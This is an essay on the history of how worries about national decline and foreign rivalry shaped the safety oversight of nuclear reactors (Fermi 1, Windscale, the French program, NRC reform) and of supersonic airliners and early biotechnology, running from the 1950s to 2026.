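*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor and written with free access to the records, attributes the urgency of the 1950s to politicians' worry about who would build the first practical nuclear power stations, rather than to a need for electricity. The United States had plenty of coal and would not need nuclear power for about a generation. Gordon Dean, the AEC's departing chairman, told Congress in 1953 that losing the lead would be "a major setback to the position of this country in the world". Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke that year of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would move toward the Soviet Union if it won. These were decline narratives because both men warned that losing would cost the nation its standing, and they came four years before Sputnik.

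In 1956 Democrats in Congress argued that the country was falling behind both the Soviet Union and Britain, which opened its Calder Hall nuclear station that October. Senator Albert Gore Sr. called reactor development a race in which "anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". He and Representative Chet Holifield sponsored a bill that would have made the AEC build several reactors itself. The Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to do the work, and the House rejected the bill by 203 votes to 191.

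Some of the people who talked most about the race were also the most worried about safety. Holifield wanted a "crash effort", but with the government's reactors on isolated sites. Murray cast the only vote against the most disputed permit of the decade. Lewis Strauss, who succeeded Dean as chairman, saw no need for a crash program and supported that permit.

### Doubts about a reactor near Detroit

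In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The plant, Fermi 1, was a fast breeder. Unlike most reactors, a fast breeder does not slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. It uses some of them to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, so it makes at least as much fuel as it consumes. The coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries away heat very well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

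Engineers had little experience with such reactors. On 29 November 1955 part of the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho melted during a test. Earlier tests had shown that under some conditions the chain reaction in this reactor sped up as it got hotter, when in a safe reactor it should slow down. The scientists had known that the core could melt and had started at low power, but the operator misunderstood an instruction and began with the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The accident happened within two seconds.

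The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advised the AEC, reported on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that Fermi 1 could run at that site without danger to the public. The committee wanted proof that heat would always slow the reactor, and it wanted to know whether the containment building would hold if the core melted and the fuel collected into a mass large enough to restart the chain reaction. It also wanted results from a larger experimental breeder, which the AEC did not expect to run before 1959.

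Members disagreed about how likely further experiments were to settle these questions. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led the committee's work on fast reactors, put his confidence at about 95 percent and said some colleagues were as low as 50. He thought the lack of a prototype was the one serious safety argument against a license. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them from "matters of apparently trivial detail".

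On 28 June Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, complained to Strauss that the country was losing its lead in reactors and cited the Detroit project as an example of delay. Strauss answered that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The next day Murray read the safety committee's conclusions into the record. The AEC then refused to give Michigan's governor the full letter. It offered the letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, but asked that it be kept confidential.

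The AEC's staff recommended a construction permit, expecting the company's new test program and the agency's own research to answer the doubts before the reactor needed a separate operating license. On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted at the meeting that the AEC would ordinarily want reasonable assurance of safety first, but said that waiting for it "might delay a very important program". The safety committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, had not changed his views, but he told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, since it had tied the project to the research they wanted.

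Nobody quoted from that meeting mentioned the Soviet Union or Britain. Rivalry had helped make the program important, and Cannon had used it to press Strauss for speed, but Vance's stated reason was that waiting would delay a program the AEC had a legal duty to promote. This suggests that the dual mandate was the more direct cause of the early permit. A regulator with no program of its own would have had less reason to object to the delay.

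### The courts and the partial meltdown

Three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. The AEC held hearings, upheld its decision and let construction continue. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the unions. The majority held that the AEC had not clearly found the reactor safe, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow one so close to a large population.

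A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that the law allowed the AEC to decide in steps and to leave its definitive finding on safety until the plant was ready to run. He noted that the Joint Committee had never tried to change this procedure. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the committee in 1956, had already complained to the government's lawyer about that argument, saying that members had kept quiet only because the case was before the courts.

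Justice William Douglas, who dissented, thought the second decision would never be made freely. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". In the experiment in Belgium, Canada and Israel, politicians were more willing than citizens to keep funding a failing project, which gives his worry some support.

The AEC did proceed cautiously once the plant was ready. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the safety committee reviewed a request to run the reactor at no more than 1 megawatt of heat. The reactor started in August 1963 and stayed below that level for more than two years. In December 1965 the company received a license for 200 megawatts, and the reactor reached 100 in July 1966.

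On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power again, fuel in two assemblies overheated. About 40 percent of one and 25 percent of the other melted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. A zirconium liner had come loose and blocked about 97 percent of the sodium flow through them. Designers had added the liner as a precaution, to protect metal guides that would spread out molten fuel after a meltdown and keep it from forming a critical mass, according to the same group's *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The accident hurt nobody, and the containment kept the radioactive material in. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

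Brooks's general warning came true, including its point about a trivial detail, but the committee's specific fears of 1956 did not. The reactor did not speed up as it heated, and the molten fuel did not restart the chain reaction. A prototype would have revealed the fault only if it had the same liner, but it would have done so far from Detroit.

### What an accident could cost

Reactor builders also worried about accidents, because no insurer would cover the worst ones. American insurance companies together offered $60 million for each plant, far more than they had ever offered any industry. In 1956 Senator Anderson asked the AEC how much damage a runaway reactor could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a study usually known by its document number, WASH-740.

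The researchers imagined a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity about 30 miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive fission products escaped. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, this would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage.

The researchers could not say how likely a major release was. Some experts declined to guess, and others put the chance at somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion a year for each reactor. The researchers warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They took the most pessimistic figure, assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, and got an average of three deaths a year. That gave each American about a one in 50 million chance a year of dying this way, against one in 5,000 for a car accident.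 The calculation was correct, but the same average could mean three deaths every year or 3,000 deaths in one city once in a thousand years, and these call for very different precautions.

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act that September. It required companies to buy the available insurance, added up to $500 million from the government and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the study's worst estimate. The $500 million figure was older than the study. Anderson had defended it with a rough estimate that an AEC commissioner gave in 1956. The AEC had asked that there be no ceiling because it thought no particular figure had a sound basis.

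Pressure for the law came mainly from business. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that without it his company would stop work on a large reactor near Chicago. Holifield, the committee's only dissenter, had argued the year before that government cover would tempt companies to take undue risks with public safety.

Price–Anderson also strengthened oversight. Anderson was still angry about Fermi 1, so he added amendments that wrote the safety committee into law, made it publish its reports on reactors and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted Congress to cover reactor owners against large claims. Listing the law as a deregulatory act would be misleading, because it opened up licensing as well as weakening the threat of lawsuits.

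By the mid-1960s companies were ordering reactors several times larger than the hypothetical one Brookhaven had studied, and the AEC asked the laboratory to update its study. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the new worst case at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC never published the update. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee only in general terms that a major accident now seemed less likely but could do more harm. The working papers were released in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act. AEC officials had worried about alarming the public just as the industry was winning its first large wave of orders, so promotion again explains the decision not to publish better than fear of a foreign rival does.

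### Windscale and the American alliance

In Britain the evidence for the influence of national standing is much more direct. The United States had ended wartime nuclear cooperation in 1946, and British leaders wanted their own weapons partly to restore it. At Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, the government built two reactors to make plutonium. Each was a large stack of graphite with uranium cartridges in horizontal channels. Fans cooled the reactor by blowing air through the channels and up a tall chimney.

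In 1954 the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Officials expected an international ban on nuclear tests, so the scientists had to finish before it came. Lorna Arnold's history *Windscale 1957* (1992) describes how this changed the work of the Windscale reactors. The bomb program needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, which the reactors had not been designed to produce. Engineers loaded them with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily, and added slightly enriched uranium to make up for the neutrons the lithium absorbed. Later cartridges held more lithium and had less protective metal. The staff were overstretched, and no outside inspector had to approve any of this.

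Graphite stores energy when neutrons knock its atoms out of place. Operators released this energy from time to time by annealing the graphite, which meant heating the reactor above its normal temperature. They began an anneal on 7 October 1957. The next day the instruments, which were not in the hottest places, suggested that the graphite was cooling too soon, so the operators heated it again. On 10 October workers looked into the channels and found the fuel on fire.

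Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. On the morning of 11 October managers pumped in water despite the risk of an explosion, and the fire died after they also shut off the air. Filters on top of the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and colleagues had called them his folly. Radioactive iodine still spread over the countryside, and for several weeks the authorities destroyed milk from farms across about 200 square miles. Researchers estimated in 2007 that the fire may have caused about 240 cancers.

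How much the hydrogen bomb program contributed to the fire depends on what burned first. The official inquiry thought the second heating had burst a uranium cartridge, which could have happened in a reactor that made only plutonium. Others have blamed the lithium and magnesium cartridges, which were there only because of the hydrogen bomb. Either way, hurried changes left the operators running a reactor they did not fully understand.

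William Penney, who led the inquiry, was also in charge of designing Britain's bombs. He was hardly independent, but his frank report criticized the instruments, the operating instructions and the organization. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, received it just after a visit to Washington, where Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to restore nuclear cooperation. The launch of Sputnik three weeks earlier had made American officials keener to work with their allies. Macmillan wrote in his diary that publishing the report "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". He had copies recalled, and on 8 November he published a shorter account that put more weight on staff mistakes. On the same day Britain exploded its first successful megaton bomb. Congress changed the law in 1958, and the public first saw Penney's full report in 1988.

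Macmillan kept a safety report from the public to protect a plan for recovering national standing. His diary can show this motive because it was a private record. The fire was already out, so the concealment cannot have contributed to it, but it made learning from the accident harder for outsiders.

The accident also led to more oversight. In 1959 Parliament passed a law that required licenses for commercial reactors, and a new nuclear inspectorate followed. But the inspectors worked within the Ministry of Power, which wanted the power stations built, and the law did not cover the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, including Windscale.

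### France: greatness first, independent regulation later

French engineers talked about national standing more openly. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht shows how they presented reactors as a way to restore France's greatness after its wartime defeat and the loss of its empire. The title translates *rayonnement*, a word for both radiation and the spread of a nation's influence. The first French reactors could produce plutonium for weapons, and they ran on natural uranium, so France did not have to buy enriched fuel from the Americans. Hecht calls the practice of building political goals into machines "technopolitics".

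In 1969 the government gave up the French reactor design for an American one that used ordinary water and seemed cheaper. Supporters of the old design considered this a national humiliation. Officials and managers at Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, argued that France could be great by building many competitive power stations, whoever had invented them. Hecht's account shows that people could attach the same idea of greatness to opposite technical choices, so that idea alone cannot explain either choice.

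On 6 March 1974, after the price of oil had quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order 13 large reactors within two years. France had little oil or gas of its own and a shrinking coal industry. Parliament did not vote on the plan. By 1999 EDF had connected 58 pressurized water reactors to the grid, and nuclear power's share of French electricity had risen from about 8 percent to more than 75 percent.

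Outside checks developed much more slowly. In 1973 the government set up a small safety office in the Ministry of Industry, which also wanted the reactors. The office relied on experts from the atomic energy commission that had developed French nuclear technology. In early 1975 about 400 scientists signed an appeal urging people to refuse new plants until they knew the risks. France created a legally independent nuclear safety authority only in 2006, 32 years after Messmer's announcement, when EDF had already finished all 58 reactors.

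The program did a great deal of good. In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from coal power killed about 25 people in Europe for each terawatt-hour of electricity, hundreds of times the figure for nuclear power. French reactors have typically produced about 400 terawatt-hours a year. If coal would otherwise have supplied a quarter of that, the program has prevented about 2,500 deaths a year and large carbon dioxide emissions. No French power reactor has had an accident that killed members of the public. The worst accidents, in 1969 and 1980, melted some fuel in two reactors of the older French design at Saint-Laurent.

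These benefits came from building reactors, though, and they count in favor of late regulation only if an independent regulator would have stopped or seriously slowed construction, which is uncertain. EDF built the same few designs repeatedly, so an independent regulator could have examined each one closely and then approved the copies quickly. Repetition also made close examination more valuable, because copies share their faults. After EDF found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in late 2021, it had to close others of similar design for inspection. With other repairs also under way, output fell in 2022 to about 279 terawatt-hours, the lowest in more than thirty years.

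### A new American regulator during the energy crisis

The oil crisis alarmed Americans too. In November 1973 President Richard Nixon called for the country to end its dependence on foreign energy by 1980, and he wanted many more reactors. Congress then abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The act gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a separate energy research agency. This counts against the idea that fear of decline usually weakens oversight.

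The idea of separating the AEC's regulatory and promotional work predated the crisis. Anderson and Holifield had proposed it in 1956, as soon as the AEC issued the Fermi 1 permit. The AEC's staff replied that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose touch with research. That objection was reasonable when few people understood reactors, but it was weaker by the early 1970s, and the AEC had lost much of its credibility. In 1971 a federal court criticized how the agency applied environmental law. At long hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics then obtained the unpublished update to WASH-740.

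Many supporters of nuclear power also wanted the separation. Nixon hoped that an agency that only regulated would license plants faster, and combining energy research in one body was popular during an oil shortage. The crisis probably helped pass a reform that critics had wanted for other reasons. The 1974 law is good evidence that fear of falling behind does not always loosen scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that such fear strengthens scrutiny, because some of the law's backers expected the new regulator to work faster rather than apply stricter standards.

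### Did strict regulation cause nuclear decline?

The new regulator soon had few plants to approve. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, and later canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. J. Storrs Hall and others who think caution causes stagnation treat this decline in orders as their best example.

There is some good evidence that regulation made American nuclear plants more expensive. The NRC and its predecessor often changed their requirements while plants were under construction, so companies had to redesign pipes and supports or rip out finished work. The changes increased after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Long delays were very expensive in those years because interest rates were high. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), found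 that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea.

The timing fits the claim less well. Orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, in the NRC's first year, before the agency had time to change much. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, had slowed suddenly after the oil shock, and utilities canceled many coal plants too.

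Engineering studies suggest that regulation was one of several causes of higher costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), examined American plants from 1976 to 1987 and traced more than half of the increase to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect costs, since supervisors spend time proving that work meets the rules.

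France is a useful comparison because reactor costs evidently rose there even though the regulator was close to the industry, not adversarial. Arnulf Grubler calculated in 2010 that the cost of French reactors per unit of capacity had more than tripled over the program. Later researchers used figures from the state auditors and found a much smaller increase, but not the steady fall that advocates of mass production expected.

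The strongest evidence against the claim is that companies have not finished most of the reactors the NRC approved. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency issued licenses for 14 new reactors at eight sites, and companies have completed two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Detroit Edison's successor applied in 2008 to build another, Fermi 3, next to the remains of Fermi 1. It received the license in 2015 but has not built the plant, because cheap natural gas had made new reactors unattractive in the meantime. A defender of the claim could reply that a quicker decision would have come before gas prices fell, and that the rules had already made the approved designs expensive.

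The NRC contributed to the problems at Vogtle by requiring new reactors to withstand the crash of a large aircraft, which led Westinghouse, the designer, to change the reactor's shield building. But Westinghouse also began construction before it had finished the detailed design, struggled with faulty prefabricated parts and went bankrupt in 2017. The two reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

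### The 2025 order and its results

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. He justified it with a narrative of national decline. According to the order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of doing so. In a companion order, he warned that foreign designs now dominated new reactor construction worldwide.

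The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors. It directed the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm, and to consider cutting staff. It also directed the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had questioned Fermi 1, to the minimum required by law. Anderson's 1957 amendment still requires the committee to exist.

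Much of the pressure for reform predated the order. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties, and President Biden signed it. The law required the NRC to add to its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) notes that the proposal combined decades of plans. Trump's story of decline therefore cannot explain where these ideas came from, though his deadlines probably explain why so many of them became public within a few months.

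In September the NRC proposed another overhaul of its rules, this time covering oversight as well as licensing. The changes would affect existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Agency officials said they wanted to remove outdated requirements and concentrate on the largest risks. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the executive order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. On that reading, Trump has given the NRC part of the AEC's old job of promoting nuclear power, although Congress created the NRC to be free of that job.

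The first major reactor rule under the order became final on 22 October 2026, a month before the deadline for the whole rewrite. Companies can now support an application with data from reactors that the energy and defense departments have tested, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). They must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the agency will make its own evaluation. The change is modest, and it could improve safety by encouraging companies to test prototypes, as Brooks wanted in 1956. Its effect will depend largely on how closely the NRC's reviewers question data from departments that are promoting the same reactors.

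Trump has also weakened the agency's independence. This could matter more than any single rule, because commissioners who can lose their jobs over a vote the president dislikes have a strong reason not to cast it. In February 2025 he required regulators, including the NRC, to send their major rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a specific reason.

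It is too early to judge the effect on accidents, because companies have not yet built and run commercial reactors under the new rules. The effect on speed is a little clearer. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build near Kemmerer, Wyoming. The review took about 18 months, well under the original schedule. The staff worked mostly under the old rules, so the agency could move faster without first weakening its requirements.

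Like Fermi 1, TerraPower's design is a sodium-cooled fast reactor, though its site is far from any city. It has no conventional containment building and relies on several other barriers to hold in radioactive material. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the NRC had put off its final judgment on those barriers until the company applied to operate the plant, when adding a containment building would be impractical. Justice Douglas had made the same objection to the Fermi 1 permit in 1961.

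## Competitiveness policy: supersonic airliners, biotechnology and aircraft certification

Warnings about lost markets and lost leadership also shaped policy toward civilian industries, but they did not always work. Congress stopped a supersonic airliner that three presidents had supported. Similar warnings later helped aircraft manufacturers win more control over their own safety approvals.

### An American answer to Concorde

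On 29 November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was designing a supersonic airliner too. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967), warned that without an American version "this nation will lose prestige in the eyes of the world", according to the State Department's published records. Diplomats were less worried and advised the government to build a safe and profitable aircraft and not to hurry merely to win a race. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, thought it made no difference to anything important in civilization whether a flight to Paris took two hours or six.

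President Kennedy sided with Halaby. In his *Remarks at Colorado Springs to the Graduating Class* (Kennedy, 1963), delivered to Air Force cadets on 5 June, he committed the government to help develop a supersonic airliner and maintain the country's lead in long-range aircraft, but promised to go no further if the first designs were not safe, fast, affordable for travelers and profitable for airlines. Later that month he told Congress that the project could fail because of technical problems, poor economics or public anger about noise.

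Kennedy already had reason to doubt the economics. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied his market estimates, had found "no economic justification" for the program, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Industry and aviation officials wanted to go ahead anyway because they feared that foreign companies would dominate the market. Kennedy gave the project to the FAA, which then had to promote an aircraft while regulating aviation, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors.

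### Eight booms a day

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, over a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom's pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) during cruise and 2 psf during acceleration. The proposal compared a boom of 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

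The FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms in Oklahoma City in 1964. About a quarter of the city's jobs were in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce celebrated the choice with a dinner, but the agency had not consulted elected officials or residents, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). Military jets flew over the city eight times a day, and the FAA received 655 complaints in the first week.

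Researchers interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times during the six months of tests. Borsky reported in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* that the jets produced 1,253 booms, averaging 1.13 pounds per square foot in the first 11 weeks and 1.60 in the last seven. The share of residents who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. The share who thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from over 90 to 73 percent.

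Borsky emphasized that an overwhelming majority could accept the sonic booms. But about one person in four could not, even though the city depended on aviation, the booms were weaker on average than the FAA had scheduled, and none came at night. Fewer than 5 percent of residents called the FAA to complain, partly because 70 percent did not know where to call, so counting complaints would have badly understated the annoyance.

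In an introduction to the study, an FAA official and the chairman of a National Academy of Sciences committee asked how large a majority the government would need to call the sonic booms acceptable, a question nobody had settled before the tests. By 1968 the program's director was predicting that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted other unpleasant effects of transport.

### How the limits gave way

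The program's safeguards weakened as the engineering became harder. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery that moved them proved too heavy. The FAA could then accept a less economical plane, accept a louder one, or cancel the program, and it chose the louder plane. The design grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and its expected sonic boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating, well above Kennedy's limits. The FAA also chose a General Electric engine over a much quieter one from Pratt and Whitney. One official told the New York Times that the agency was "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom".

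When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he ordered two reviews, one by officials and one by outside experts. One panel of officials concluded that foreign competition, the original reason for the program, was not materializing, because Concorde was noisy, had limited range and would be expensive to fly. Another panel thought a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable. The outside experts, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead in September, saying he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His staff kept Garwin's report secret.

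By then, all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping the program had been met. They had failed as a check because the people who applied them also wanted the aircraft. The belief in a dangerous foreign lead had persisted despite the government's own evidence against it, as the belief in a missile gap had.

### Congress refuses

In 1967 two Bostonians, the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from his home in the evenings and sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the booms. A coalition of opponents later persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the supersonic airliner. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, calculated that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the plane than they would receive in contracts.

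Garwin testified before Congress that the plane would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. Researchers later changed their minds about which exhaust gases mattered most, but Train's testimony led Congress to take the ozone risk seriously.

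Supporters answered with a narrative of decline. In a speech on 23 February 1971, William Magruder, who directed the supersonic airliner program, warned that the American aerospace industry might not survive in its present form without it (*Remarks Prepared for Delivery by William M. Magruder*, 1971). He quoted an Air Force official who linked the country's shrinking technological lead to its employment and standard of living. On 18 March the House voted against further money by 218 to 204, and then by 215 to 204 on a roll call (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). That day, Transportation Secretary John Volpe predicted that the country "will lose leadership in the most important field of this air-space age" (*Statement by Secretary of Transportation John A. Volpe*, 1971).

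Nixon also used the argument in private. On the morning of the Senate vote, 24 March, he met Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* (1971) lists American prestige and competition with the Soviet Union and France among their topics. The conversation shows that Nixon thought the argument might persuade a senator worried about costs, but it doesn't prove that he believed it himself, since he was trying to win a vote.

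Nixon also offered more ordinary inducements. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith, who was undecided, that he would keep open a naval shipyard on the border of her state. She showed the letter to reporters. The Senate rejected the funding by 51 votes to 46 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, 1971). In May the House voted to revive the program, and Nixon's *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* praised American technological leadership for contributing to "the progress of civilization". The Senate then rejected the funding again.

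The government had spent $864 million and expected the cost of ending the contracts to bring the total to about $1.1 billion, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink. American companies did not lose their lead as predicted, and kept building most of the world's large airliners for about three more decades.

### Why Britain and France went on

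British ministers had also heard that Concorde's economics were poor. In 1962 R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, told the cabinet that the aircraft might enhance British and French prestige but could not be justified on normal economic grounds. The draft agreement that July covered only further studies, but by late November it committed both countries to design and produce the aircraft. The final treaty contained no break clause, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1973).

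In June 1964 an official told the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, in a secret note that the rational course would probably be to drop Concorde. But the plane had become "so much a symbol of modernisation", the official wrote, that this was not practical politics (The National Archives, *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde*, 1964).

Harold Wilson won the election that October. He had argued that Britain had declined during thirteen years of Conservative government and needed a technological revolution, according to *Perfidious Albion?*, a history of Britain's withdrawal from the Airbus project. Yet within days his government tried to cancel Concorde as a costly prestige project. Wilson could believe that Britain was declining and still reject this symbol of renewal, because he could blame the decline on wasted money. *A Treaty too Far?* explains that his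 ministers stayed in the project after discovering that leaving could expose Britain to heavy penalties and cost more than staying.

Both governments had private advice that supersonic airliners made little economic sense, and politicians in both countries talked about prestige. Congress could end the American program by refusing one year's funding, while a British government would have had to break a treaty with a partner that wanted to continue. American opponents had also made the vote a national issue. In 1969, when the officials' reviews were already public but few voters cared, Congress had funded the plane by a wide margin.

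Concorde's development cost the British and French governments more than £1,700 million, about ten times the first estimate. British Airways and Air France, the only customers, received seven aircraft each. The hurry to build it did not obviously loosen safety checks. Pilots flew about 5,500 hours of tests, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. In July 2000 a Concorde hit debris on a Paris runway, burst a tire and caught fire, killing 113 people. It was the plane's only fatal accident, but the fleet was so small that this record is weak evidence of whether the certification was adequate.

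Europe's serious challenge to Boeing came from the Airbus A300, an ordinary subsonic wide-body jet that France and Germany continued to develop after the British government withdrew from the project in 1969. Magruder had listed the Airbus among Europe's ambitions in his 1971 speech, so he was partly right about the competition, but funding an American supersonic airliner would have done nothing to counter it.

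### The ban over land and the order to lift it

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Researchers had not identified a level of boom that the public would accept. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency objected to the boom rather than the speed, and expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. The ban was easy to adopt because Congress had already ended the American program and no domestic manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell.

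In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land within 180 days (White House, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025). He presented the old rules as a cause of lost American leadership, although no country had a supersonic airliner in service.

The FAA missed the deadline by about seven months. It published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The proposal would replace the ban with a noise limit of 0.11 psf at the ground. An operator would have to show by measurement or modeling that its flights stayed below the limit, and could then fly without permission for each flight.

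| Boom | Pressure at the ground (psf) |
|---|---|
| Kennedy's limit for cruising, 1963 | 1.5 |
| Oklahoma City, average of first 11 weeks, 1964 | 1.13 |
| Oklahoma City, average of last seven weeks, 1964 | 1.60 |
| Boeing's design while cruising, 1969 | 2.0 |
| FAA's proposed limit, 2026 | 0.11 |

Airlines would at first rely on Mach cutoff, which means flying at a height and speed at which the air bends the sonic boom back upward. Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in 2025 (AIN, 2026). The House passed a bill on supersonic flight in March 2026. The FAA still has to set noise limits for takeoff and landing before manufacturers can certify an airliner, and it aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. The 1973 ban remains in force until then.

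Talk of leadership may explain why the FAA acted in 2026, but a better technique allowed it to act without exposing people to booms like those of 1964. If the agency later raises the limit to suit a manufacturer that cannot meet it, that would be much closer to what happened in the 1960s.

### Fear of Japan and the first rules for biotechnology

By the late 1970s, American business leaders worried more about Japan than about Europe. Robert Noyce, a founder of the chip company Intel, said of Japanese competitors in 1978, "They are out to slit our throats." Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the mid-1980s, and Japan's trade surplus with the United States grew rapidly. According to Phenomenal World, Paul Tsongas, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1992, summed up the mood by saying that the Cold War was over and that Japan and Germany had won. Huntington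 had already argued that Japan would not overtake the United States, and the Japanese economy stagnated soon afterwards.

Biotechnology seemed a likely next target. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry named it as one of the technologies essential to the country's future industries. In *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the United States was ahead and that Japan would probably be its main competitor. But the office concluded that research funding, trained staff and finance for companies mattered more to the outcome than safety regulation. Japan's rules for genetic engineering had also been stricter than America's. The report therefore gave little support to anyone who wanted weaker rules because of Japan.

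The immediate problem was legal. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The National Institutes of Health approved the experiment, but the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped it because the agency had not properly examined the environmental effects. No federal law dealt specifically with releasing engineered organisms, and the agency's guidelines bound only federally funded research.

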